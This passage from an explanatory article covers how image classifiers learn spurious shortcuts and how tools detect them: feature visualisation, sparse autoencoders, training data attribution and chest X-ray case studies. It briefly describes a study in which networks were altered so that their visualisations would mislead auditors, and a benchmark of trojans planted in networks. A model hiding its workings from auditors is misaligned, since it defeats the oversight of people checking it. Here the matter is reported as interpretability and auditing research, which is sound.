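| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
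| Vision transformer (ViT-B) | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| EVA | Larger mixed collection | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The features also affected networks that weren't used to find them, so they seem to come largely from ImageNet's pictures. ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with many more classes, has separate classes for some of these features, such as bird feeders. Pretraining on it improved the scores, but "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected. These classifiers are several years old, and their scores don't show how much current ones rely on the same features.

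Comparisons between networks need care because the photographs had to fool two of four particular networks and the robust ResNet-50 supplied the ranking. A network outside that group will tend to look better for this reason alone. A high score also doesn't guarantee correct labels. If a classifier gives "hummingbird" a probability of 0.99 for every hummingbird and 0.90 for every empty feeder, its spurious score for the class is 1, but it labels every feeder "hummingbird".

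### The SpuFix correction

SpuFix subtracts the positive contributions of the components that people marked as spurious:

corrected score = original score − Σ_l max(0, α_l(x))

In the example with two deep features, it lowers the score of the picture with the feeder by 2.8 points and leaves the score of a picture with a negative α unchanged. It requires no retraining or new labels.

Other classifiers have different deep features, so SpuFix first finds a matching direction in each. It uses the class's training pictures to look for the direction along which the new classifier's contributions vary most closely with the original α. It then removes the positive part along that direction.

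The correction raised the robust network's spurious score by 0.133 and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. Neuhaus and colleagues argue that some of the answers it no longer got right had been right for the wrong reason, since cropping had removed the class object from some test pictures of balance beams and ice-hockey pucks. For the other classifiers in the table, accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points, but the spurious score rose by only 0.003 to 0.025.

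The robust network's result partly reflects the design of the test. Spurious ImageNet's photographs were selected using that network's α values, and SpuFix removes the same values from the network's scores. The smaller gains for other networks better indicate what a builder can expect.

### Can people trust synthetic pictures?

The synthetic pictures in this search are a form of *feature visualisation*. The software starts with noise or a grey picture, computes how each pixel affects a unit's activation, changes the pixels slightly to increase that activation, and repeats. The result shows what activates the unit most, which may differ from what activates it in photographs.

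Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network in which the two have nothing in common. They added a unit A that combines a unit F, which responds to feathers, with a unit D, which responds to doughnuts:

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

Here k is a large number and E is the output of a small classifier, 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures. For a photograph, the doughnut term is zero, so A equals F. During visualisation, the feather term is zero, so A equals D and the software draws a doughnut. When the researchers did this to the whole last layer of Inception-V1, its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 produce nearly identical pictures without changing its accuracy.

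A company could use such tricks to mislead an outside auditor, but most developers don't manipulate their own networks this way. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They visualised its class units, fed the resulting images back into the network, and compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same class. On their similarity scale, 1 is the value for two photographs of the same class and 0 is the value for photographs of different classes.

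The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activations for a synthetic cat resembled those for real cats about as much as the activations for a photograph of a pizza or an aeroplane would. Similarity rose only in the last third. The synthetic pictures may still show something that the class unit responds to, but they are poor evidence of how the network processes a photograph of a cat.

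Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing which pictures activate a unit most and least cannot guarantee a useful prediction of its activation on a new picture, even whether that activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Better software cannot remove this limit. For example, one unit's activation might rise steadily with the amount of grass, while another's stays at zero until grass fills the picture. Both units have the same most and least activating pictures but respond differently to an ordinary meadow. The proof covers ordinary neural networks and even convex functions. It concerns guarantees for every possible input, so a visualisation may still be informative about typical pictures.

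They advise using feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm. Neuhaus and colleagues worked roughly this way, using synthetic pictures to choose candidates and real photographs to check them.

### Recovering planted triggers

People may find a visualisation convincing without learning anything true from it. A stricter test of a visualisation tool is to plant a bug in a network and ask people to identify it with the tool's help. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) describes a benchmark of 12 such bugs of three types, called *trojans*. Each makes the network misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the picture.

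The benchmark tests 16 attribution methods on images that contain the trigger, which a developer looking for an unknown bug would not normally have. Casper (2024) reports in *Practical Diagnostic Tools for Deep Neural Networks* that even with this help, most of the methods located the trigger no better than an edge detector.

Feature synthesis tools generate pictures from the network itself, so they need no examples of the trigger. The benchmark compares seven existing tools and two new ones. People looked at the pictures and tried to pick the trigger from eight options. The new tools, which use the network's internal representations to create recognisable adversarial features, were the most useful. But Casper found that no tool led people to the right answer more than 50% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

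Finding a real shortcut could be harder outside a benchmark, where nobody provides a list of eight options that includes the right one. But a builder can follow up on a vague impression by editing pictures, which the multiple-choice test did not allow.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because a layer represents more features than it has units. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of directions n_j and rewrites each list of activations a as a sum of a few of them:

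â = b + f₁(a)·n₁ + f₂(a)·n₂ + …

The coefficients f_j are called *latents*, and each direction has length one. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ · Σ_j |f_j(a)|

averaged over many inputs. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second drives most latents to zero, as the absolute-value penalty in a sparse decision layer does with weights.

Suppose b is zero, a = (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct a exactly with latents of 3 and 4 on the first two directions, at a penalty of 7λ, or with a single latent of 5 on the third, at a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favors the third direction. If grass pictures often produce activations in that direction, the latent may come to respond to grass. But the objective doesn't refer to class labels or human concepts, so a person or another model has to work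 out what each latent means.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used sparse autoencoders to remove spurious dependences. They trained autoencoders on each layer of a CLIP model and expanded 768 activations into 49,152 latents. CLIP had to classify birds, where the background was the spurious cue, and the gender of celebrities, where the cue was blond hair. They found latents that were more active on average when the cue was present and set them to zero. As a baseline, they did the same with the network's ordinary units.

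| Worst-group accuracy, best layer | Unmodified | Ordinary units set to zero | Latents set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, background cue | 22.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| Gender, hair-colour cue | 77.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |

The latents worked better than the units, but the gains were small. The gender percentages are consistent with a group of 180 pictures, which would mean the latents led to six more correct classifications than the unmodified network. The table also shows results for the best of 12 layers, which tends to exaggerate the effect. When the researchers allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to 4%, worst-group accuracy reached 36.6% for birds and 86.7% for gender. CLIP still misclassified most of the birds in the worst group, either because the latents captured only part of the background or because the classifier had other weaknesses.

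The method did better against misleading text, such as the word "tiger" written on a photograph of something else. Setting 495 latents to zero raised accuracy on three collections of such pictures from 66% to 72%, 63% to 67% and 54% to 79%. It lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures by 0.7 points. An existing defence, which adds a learned token to the text input, scored 73%, 66% and 83% on the same three collections.

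A latent may also respond to a feature but have little effect on the output. Joseph and colleagues raised 12,000 latents in a late layer to very high values, one at a time, and only 1,322 changed CLIP's output enough to pass their threshold.

Researchers have turned this kind of removal into a standard test for text. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a set-up in which a linear classifier learns professions from biased data, with only male professors and female nurses. The tester sets the latents most closely linked to gender to zero and measures accuracy on balanced data. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses a score that can be written as

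(accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If removal raises accuracy from 70% to 80% and an unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 10/25, or 0.4. The tester first trains a linear probe to predict gender, then uses it to choose the latents. The tester must therefore already suspect this cue and have labels for it, so the test does not measure how well an autoencoder reveals an unknown shortcut.

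Some of an autoencoder's apparent success may not depend on learning a good dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a fully trained autoencoder for a language model with one whose dictionary directions were frozen during training. On classification tasks, the best single latent for each task scored 0.72 on average with the learned dictionary and 0.67 with the frozen one. The gap was wider when latents were used to edit the model's behaviour, with scores of 0.72 and 0.56. In a similar comparison on CLIP, some trained latents clearly responded to one concept, but many in the middle layers were hard to tell from random ones.

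### Comparison with a linear probe

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders offer anything that simpler tools do not. For 113 classification tasks, they trained probes on either a language model's activations or the autoencoder latents computed from them. When the probes used the last token, the latents beat the best simple baseline on only 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% against a better baseline that also used the whole text.

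One task was to distinguish human-written text from ChatGPT text. Given a random pair of one human and one ChatGPT text, a single latent ranked them correctly 82% of the time, but it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. This led the researchers to check how the texts ended. ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space, so a classifier could score well using only the final character.

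The autoencoder had exposed a spurious correlation, but a logistic-regression probe could have exposed it too. When the researchers ran that probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The autoencoder was mostly just more convenient, because public databases already contain descriptions of many latents. Some of those descriptions are wrong. For example, one latent that identified Italian places almost perfectly was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

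Latents may also be better at separating cues that a single probe would combine. In one case, Kantamneni and colleagues found many apparent labelling errors in a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent classified the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately than logistic regression, although the two were about equally accurate overall.

A latent can itself depend on an unintended feature. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, scoring 0.99 where guessing would score 0.5. It scored only 0.64 on French translations because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", did not reveal this, and the researchers discovered it only by translating the phrase into 15 languages and comparing the activations.

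## Tracing predictions to training examples

A concept vector or a latent can show that a network responds to spider webs, but not which training photographs caused that response. Training data attribution addresses this by estimating how a prediction would change if the builder removed certain training examples and retrained the network. If removing 50 photographs of spiders on webs lowers a test picture's "spider" score much more than removing 50 other spider photographs, the network may have learned to use the webs.

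Retraining directly measures how a set of training examples affects a prediction, but each run tests only one set. Even a small dataset like CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures, contains about 1.25 billion pairs. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict the results of retraining.

### Influence functions

Influence functions are an older tool from statistics, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to deep networks in 2017. Suppose training has found the weights that minimise the average loss. Giving training example i slightly more say in that average moves the minimum slightly, and an output f for test input x then changes at the rate

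influence of i = −∇f(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L_i

Here ∇L_i and ∇f(x) are the gradients of the example's loss and the network's output with respect to the network's weights. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Removing one of n examples lowers its share by 1/n, so the predicted change in the output is −influence/n.

A model with a single weight w, which is also its output, illustrates the calculation. Each example has a target t and a loss of ½(w − t)², so the best w is the average target. For targets of 1, 1 and 4, w is 2. The third example has a gradient of −2 and H is 1, so its influence is 2. The formula predicts that removing this example lowers w by 2/3, to 1.33, but w actually falls to 1, the average of the remaining targets. With 1,000 examples, the formula would miss the true change by 0.1%.

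Deep networks break the assumptions behind the formula because their loss has many valleys and ridges, and training often stops before it reaches a minimum. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) explains that the loss may then curve downwards in some directions. Koh and Liang address this by adding a constant to the curvature in every direction, but the result then depends on the constant. For example, if the curvature in one direction is 0.01, its inverse is 100, and adding a constant of 0.01 halves the inverse to 50. Without the constant, a small measurement error that turns 0.01 into −0.005 changes the inverse from 100 to −200.

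The Hessian is also very large. For a network with ten million weights, it has 100 trillion entries, so software can only approximate the calculation. When Park, Georgiev and colleagues tested influence functions in *TRAK* (2023), they had to restrict them to the last layer because with more layers the calculation diverged or ran out of memory. They also cite Basu, Pope and Feizi, who found the estimates fragile in deep networks.

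Bacha and George also found that many of the training pictures with the highest influence were outliers or had high losses. Earlier studies had found that such examples, including mislabelled ones, rank near the top for many different test pictures, so they explain little about any one test picture.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, took the opposite approach. They retrained networks on a huge scale and fitted a simple formula to the results:

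1. Draw a random subset of the training set, such as half of it.
2. Train a network from scratch on that subset.
3. Record the network's *margin* on the test picture, which is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class.
4. Repeat with many other subsets.
5. Fit the formula

margin ≈ θ_0 + θ_1·z_1 + θ_2·z_2 + …

where z_i is 1 if the subset contained training example i and 0 if it did not. The fitted weights θ are the *datamodel* for that test picture. An absolute-value penalty sets most of them to zero, as it does in a sparse decision layer.

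LIME estimates how much each patch of an image affects a prediction by removing patches, and datamodels use a similar method with training examples. A training set with some examples missing is still an ordinary training set, so datamodels avoid the missingness bias that affects LIME.

In a made-up example, the constant θ_0 for a test picture of a spider is 0.1. Two training photographs of spiders on webs have weights of 0.4 each, and one photograph of a spider without a web has a weight of 0.1. The datamodel predicts a margin of 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0 for the full training set and 0.2 without the two web photographs. If the builder removes those two photographs, retrains and measures a margin of 0.35, the linear formula was wrong by 0.15.

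Redundancy is one source of such errors. Suppose two training photographs are near-duplicates, and the margin is 1 if the subset contains either or both and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit over random halves is 0.25 + 0.5·z_1 + 0.5·z_2. It predicts that removing one photograph lowers the margin from 1.25 to 0.75, but the margin stays at 1.

For CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks, each on a random half of the data. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors would need about a week. The same networks can be used for every test picture. In total, the researchers trained about four million networks, including those for subsets of other sizes and for a second dataset of satellite images.

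The predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99 on new random halves of CIFAR-10. But this figure pools many test pictures, and some are easy whichever half the network is trained on, so a formula based only on which pictures are easy would also score well. Ilyas and colleagues report that the linear relationship also held for individual pictures.

In a harder test, the researchers removed between 10 and 1,280 training pictures that various methods had linked to a test picture, instead of random ones, and then retrained. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for the satellite images.

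They also used datamodels to find small sets of training pictures that a prediction depended on. For about half of 300 CIFAR-10 test pictures, removing about 200 to 250 well-chosen training pictures (roughly 0.4% to 0.5% of the data) made newly trained networks misclassify the test picture on average. Retraining confirmed the estimates for over 90% of the 300. Many correct predictions therefore depend on a few hundred examples, which a builder can check for a shared background or mark.

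A datamodel describes what a training procedure produces on average over many networks, so it can't explain why one network behaves differently from another that started from a different random seed.

### How TRAK avoids mass retraining

TRAK (tracing with the randomly projected after kernel) aims to make similar predictions using far fewer networks. It treats a trained network as a much simpler model for which statisticians already have a good formula.

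**Linearise.** For classification, TRAK explains the output f = ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the right class. Near the trained weights θ*, it replaces the network with a straight-line approximation:

f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + ∇f(θ*) · (θ − θ*)

The network now behaves like logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, whose input for each example is the gradient ∇f instead of the pixels.

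A gradient has one entry for every weight in the network. TRAK shortens it by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers. The resulting list, φ, has 20,000 entries for CIFAR-10 and 4,000 for BERT. This random projection approximately preserves how closely any two gradients align.

**Score.** The known formula for logistic regression, slightly simplified, then gives each training example its attribution:

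τ_i = φ(x)ᵀ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ · φ_i · (1 − p_i)

The table Φ holds the projected gradients of all the training examples, and p_i is the probability that the network gives to example i's label. Suppose each projected gradient is a single number, 2 for the test picture and 4 for a training picture, and ΦᵀΦ is 40. If the network gives the training picture's label a probability of 0.5, the attribution is 2 × 4 / 40 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.1. At a probability of 0.9 it is 0.02, because an example that the network already classifies confidently changes it little during training.

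TRAK repeats these steps for several networks trained on different random subsets and averages the results, which reduces the effect of random seeds. For tasks with many classes, it then sets small attributions to zero.

Park and colleagues compared TRAK with other methods using the *linear datamodelling score*. They drew 100 random halves of the training set, trained five networks on each and averaged the five outputs for each test example. A method predicts the output for a half by adding up its attributions for the training examples in that half. The score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs over the 100 halves, averaged over 2,000 test examples. If a method predicts 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for three subsets and the actual outputs are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, it has swapped the top two and scores 0.5. Because only the order counts, a method whose predictions are all ten times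 too large can still score 1.

The comparison included TracIn, which measures how well the gradients of a training example and a test example line up at several points during training. Times are in minutes on one graphics processor.

| Classifier | Method | Networks trained | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 |
| | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 |
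| | TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 |
| | Influence functions | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 |
| Question answering, BERT | TRAK | 10 | 640 | 0.416 |
| | Datamodels | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |
| | TracIn | 1 | 284 | 0.077 |
| | Influence functions | 1 | 18,000 | 0.114 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 |
| | Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 |
| | TracIn | 1 | 76 | 0.008 |
| | Influence functions | 20 | over 100,000 | 0.037 |

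On ImageNet, TRAK took about two days and datamodels took about a year. Datamodels can outperform TRAK if they use even more trained networks. Influence functions are slow because they approximate the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, repeatedly for each test example. Park and colleagues estimated the total time for this by timing a small sample and scaling up.

TRAK's scores are the best in the table for the computation spent, but a rank correlation of 0.19 is still weak. TRAK and datamodels also often disagree about individual examples. Among the CIFAR-10 training pictures with nonzero datamodel weights, the two methods' rankings had a correlation of only 0.26, even when TRAK used 100 networks. A pattern shared by hundreds of high-ranking pictures is more reliable evidence than the top-ranked picture alone.

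The training examples that most resemble an input are not always the ones that most influenced the model's prediction. Park and colleagues trained a CLIP model on captioned photographs, then removed the 400 training examples that TRAK ranked highest for a given photograph and its caption. After retraining, the similarity between the model's representations of the photograph and the caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours in the model's representation space instead lowered it by only 0.11.

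### Comparing two training procedures

Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, use datamodels to find features that networks use after one training procedure but not after another. Their method needs no prior suspicion about the feature. It first computes a datamodel for every test picture under each procedure and scales all of them to length one. It then takes the part of the first datamodel that the second doesn't share:

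residual = θ¹ − (θ¹ · θ²) θ²

Suppose a datamodel has two weights, the first for a plain photograph of a spider and the second for a photograph of a spider with a web. If θ¹ = (0.6, 0.8) and θ² = (1, 0), the residual is (0, 0.8), so only the web photograph still has a nonzero weight. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the residuals vary most, and the software collects the test pictures whose residuals align best with each direction. A person looks for what these pictures have in common, then tests that guess by editing other pictures.

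Shah and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on Living17, a set of 17 animal classes taken from ImageNet. They trained some networks with standard data augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training pictures, and others without it. The networks averaged 89% accuracy with augmentation and 81% without.

ModelDiff picked out a group of test pictures that all showed spiders on webs. The researchers suspected that augmentation had made the networks rely more on webs, so they laid a faint web pattern over pictures of all kinds. The average probability of "spider" rose by 11 to 15 percentage points (the paper gives several figures) for networks trained with augmentation and by about 1 point for networks trained without it. Stronger patterns widened the gap. After seeing a second group of pictures, the researchers tried yellow polka dots, which raised the probability of "salamander"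 by 14 points with augmentation and 2 without.

Someone choosing a network by test score would pick one of the augmented networks, which rely more on webs. Random cropping may contribute to this reliance, since a crop can cut out the spider and leave a piece of web labelled "spider". The overlay shows that something about the pattern affects the prediction, and the networks trained without augmentation are a useful control. Overlaying another fine pattern, such as cracked glass, would help show whether the augmented networks respond to webs or to thin lines in general.

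Pretraining on ImageNet can also change which shortcuts a classifier learns. In networks that sort birds into landbirds and waterbirds, pretraining removed a reliance on the colour yellow but added a weaker one on human faces in the background. Adding a face raised the probability of "landbird" by 3 or 4 points for the pretrained networks and hardly changed it for the others.

ModelDiff can find differences even among pictures that both kinds of network classify alike, which a comparison of predictions would miss. But it removes whatever the two training procedures share, so if both had led the networks to use webs equally, the residuals would not show it.

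Estimating datamodels for both procedures takes a lot of compute. Park and colleagues repeated the augmentation study with TRAK attributions and recovered similar features, including the webs, with about a hundredth of the compute.

### Finding the responsible pixels in training pictures

A list of influential photographs still leaves a person to guess what the network took from them. Bacha and George combine training data attribution with a gradient map. They first measure how well the loss gradients of a training and a test picture line up:

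S = cos(∇L_train, ∇L_test)

A high value of S means that a training step on the training picture would also reduce the loss on the test picture. The method computes how S changes with each pixel of the training picture and averages the maps over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does. The resulting map depends on the test picture. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map marks the person when the test picture shows a person and the dog when it shows a dog.

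In their main demonstration, Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep training pictures. The network learned to use the square and often misclassified sheep without it as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM marked the sheep, because no map of the test picture could mark the real cause, the missing square. The most influential training picture showed a sheep with the square, and its map marked the square.

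This improves on maps of test pictures, but the square may be bright on the map partly because it is conspicuous, as with the watermarks in the cat and dog experiment. A balanced control like the one used there, with the square on half the pictures of each animal, would help test this.

In a follow-up experiment, Bacha and George added a patch to between 0% and 100% of the dog pictures in a small dataset of dogs, ships and cars. As the share rose, networks increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the most important pixels in the training pictures fell inside the patch. But a higher share also puts more patched dogs among the pictures examined, which alone could produce some of the trend.

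They also checked whether the marked pixels matter for learning. They kept only the top-ranked pixels of a training picture, replaced the rest with an average colour and trained the network on the result for one more step. With the top 20% of pixels, the loss on the test picture fell by 0.078. With a random 20%, it rose by 0.083. The advantage was statistically clear with up to 60% of the pixels kept, but not with 70%. The 1,000 comparisons at each level involved only 50 test pictures, so the published margins of error are probably too narrow.

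The alignment score may be the least reliable part of this method. Bacha and George chose it because it takes little compute and tends to select training pictures that make sense to people. Park and colleagues tested a similar score, a version of TracIn that uses cosines, and found it no better than TracIn at predicting the results of retraining. The map may therefore mark the right pixels in a training picture whose removal would barely change the prediction. Erasing the square from the training pictures and retraining would show whether the square drives the prediction in this example.

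### Removing the examples that cause a bias

If attribution can predict the effect of removing examples, a builder can use it to choose which ones to remove. Saachi Jain, Kimia Hamidieh and colleagues introduced D3M (data debiasing with datamodels) for this purpose in 2024. It needs labels for the groups of concern, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, in the validation set but not in the training set.

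D3M uses TRAK to estimate how each training example affects the network's performance on each group. It adds up these effects, giving more weight to groups with higher losses, then removes the examples with the most harmful totals and retrains. Suppose cows on sand have a weight of 0.8 and cows on grass 0.2. A training example that lowers the output for cows on sand by 0.3 and raises it for cows on grass by 0.1 has a total of −0.24 + 0.02 = −0.22, so it is a candidate for removal.

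D3M is meant to discard only the harmful training examples. The usual alternative is to discard examples until every group is the same size, which can remove most of the data. Because D3M adds up many uncertain attributions, a builder should compare the resulting network with one retrained after removing the same number of random examples.

Removing examples only helps if the classifier can learn the intended feature from the ones that remain. If every sheep in the training set has a red square, taking out the pictures with squares leaves no sheep. Editing out the squares is better in that case, and a map of the training pictures shows where to edit.

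### Accuracy and cost since 2025

In 2025, Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom greatly improved on these accuracy figures with a method called MAGIC. It differentiates through the entire training run, so it needs neither the Hessian formula nor a linear approximation of the finished network. They report predictions close to the results of retraining when the builder removes a small part of the data. MAGIC requires a pass back through the whole training run for each output the builder wants to explain, so it suits a single total, such as the loss on all cows on sand, better than thousands of separate predictions.

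Other recent work attributes behaviour to whole stages of training. Many classifiers now start from a pretrained network, and a builder may want to know whether a shortcut came from pretraining or fine-tuning. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) define a stage's effect as how much the final network's performance differs from what it would have been without that stage's updates. They point out that most data attribution methods describe the average network a dataset would produce and ignore the order of training, whereas their method follows one particular training run.

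The method estimates how far each update moved the weights and carries that difference forward through the later steps. In the simplest case, with one weight and no momentum or weight decay, every later step multiplies the difference by

1 − (learning rate × curvature)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the change made by an early update by 0.8. If that update moved the weight by 0.5, the change shrinks to about 0.05 after ten steps. Later training therefore erases the effects of early updates fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply.

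The software calculates these differences once and can then apply them to any test input without retraining. Zhang and colleagues report that their method identified the stages associated with spurious correlations in image classifiers and toxic text detectors. The method adds up the effects of separate updates as if they did not interact, so its error can grow when a stage contains many updates. A builder can check the estimate with one extra training run that leaves out the suspected stage.

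## A full investigation: chest X-ray classifiers

Researchers have gathered most of the kinds of evidence described so far about classifiers that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. Hospitals differ in their patients, their scanners and the marks they leave on scans, so a classifier could learn many different shortcuts. The classifiers studied in 2018 and 2020 are now outdated, but work from 2024 to 2026 has found related problems in newer ones.

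### Pneumonia classifiers at new hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks on scans from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana scans for testing. The table gives the *AUC*, the chance that a classifier ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

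| Trained on | New scans from the same source | The other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

Three of the five drops were statistically significant: the two between NIH and Mount Sinai, and the one from 0.931 to 0.815. Indiana had only 39 scans with pneumonia, so the test there could easily miss a smaller drop.

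A drop in performance at a new hospital is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the classifier uses a shortcut. The hospitals also labelled scans differently, which could explain some of the drop. Mount Sinai's labels, for example, counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility.

The classifier that scored 0.931 on the mixed test scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone, about the same as the classifiers trained at one hospital. It was hardly better than they were at ranking patients within a hospital, so most of its advantage on the mixed test came from telling the hospitals apart.

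### How a hospital marker predicts disease

Suppose hospital A has 100 scans, 40 of them with pneumonia, and hospital B has 250 scans, 10 of them with pneumonia. Technicians at A place a metal token in the corner of every scan. A classifier that uses only the token can assign a 40% chance of pneumonia to scans with the token and a 4% chance to the rest.

Hospital A has 80% of the pneumonia cases (40 of 50) and 20% of the scans without pneumonia (60 of 300). Counting ties as half, the classifier's AUC is

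0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80

Within either hospital, every scan gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5.

The real difference was larger, with pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans and 1.2% of NIH's. Zech and colleagues found that ranking scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

A separate network, trained to identify which hospital a scan came from, was correct for 99.95% of NIH scans and 99.98% of Mount Sinai scans. Its activation maps highlighted metal tokens, but most parts of an NIH scan were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not hide it. This result shows that the scans contain information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia classifiers used it.

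To test whether the classifier used the hospital to predict pneumonia, the researchers varied how strongly pneumonia correlated with the hospital. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall share with pneumonia at 5%.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on mixed test | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
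| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The mixed-test score rose as the hospital became more informative, while the Indiana score did not. This is good evidence that the classifiers learned to use the hospital in their predictions. The evidence that this made them worse in Indiana is weaker, because the margins of error for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the first experiment, the classifier trained on both hospitals had the highest Indiana score despite its large drop. A builder choosing between classifiers should therefore compare their external scores as well as the size of each drop.

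Using data from a single hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network could tell Mount Sinai's portable scans of ward patients from those of emergency patients with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia appeared in 41.1% of the ward scans and 32.8% of the emergency scans. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency scans were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

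### COVID-19 classifiers and their test results

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took positive and negative scans from different collections, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such classifiers and investigated what the classifiers had learned.

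The first dataset combined 112,120 negative scans from NIH with 408 positive ones gathered mostly from figures in scientific papers. The second combined 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive scans from the Valencia region of Spain. Its negative and positive scans were more alike, but they still came from separate collections made at different times.

The classifiers had AUCs above 0.99 on new scans from their own dataset, but DeGrave and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so even at 0.76, the classifier had lost roughly half of its advantage over guessing.

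The researchers checked some other explanations for the drop. It also occurred with simpler networks. It persisted when they counted Valencia scans as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a mismatch between laboratory results and visible disease was not the main cause. These checks make a shortcut more likely, but they don't show what the shortcut is.

### Maps and generated scans

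To look for the cause, DeGrave and colleagues made attribution maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that uses many baselines. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the letters that label the left or right side of the body, arrows left over from published figures, the edges of the image, and the outlines of the heart and diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use these other regions to look for COVID-19.

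The maps were useful for choosing what to test next, but they are weak evidence on their own because letters and arrows are as conspicuous as the planted tags and watermarks in earlier experiments.

The next step used CycleGAN, a method that trains one network, G, to make negative scans look positive and another, F, to do the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish the generated scans from real ones, which pushes G and F to make convincing changes. A penalty on the difference between F(G(x)) and the original scan x discourages unnecessary changes.

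The generated scans had cloudier or clearer lungs, as you would expect with real signs of disease. They also had different side markers and brightness at the borders, which is consistent with patients having been positioned differently.

CycleGAN learns from the two sets of scans without using the classifier, so its changes show how the sets differ and which features a classifier *could* use. DeGrave and colleagues then gave the generated scans to their classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. At least one of the changes must have affected the predictions, but the experiment can't show which, because the lungs, markers and borders all changed together. A generated scan may also contain patterns too faint for people to see.

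### Editing markers and shoulders

The researchers therefore edited one feature at a time. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative scan. In another negative scan, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in positive scans. The table shows the classifier's log odds of COVID-19, ln[p / (1 − p)], and the corresponding probability p.

| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
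|---|---|---|---|---|
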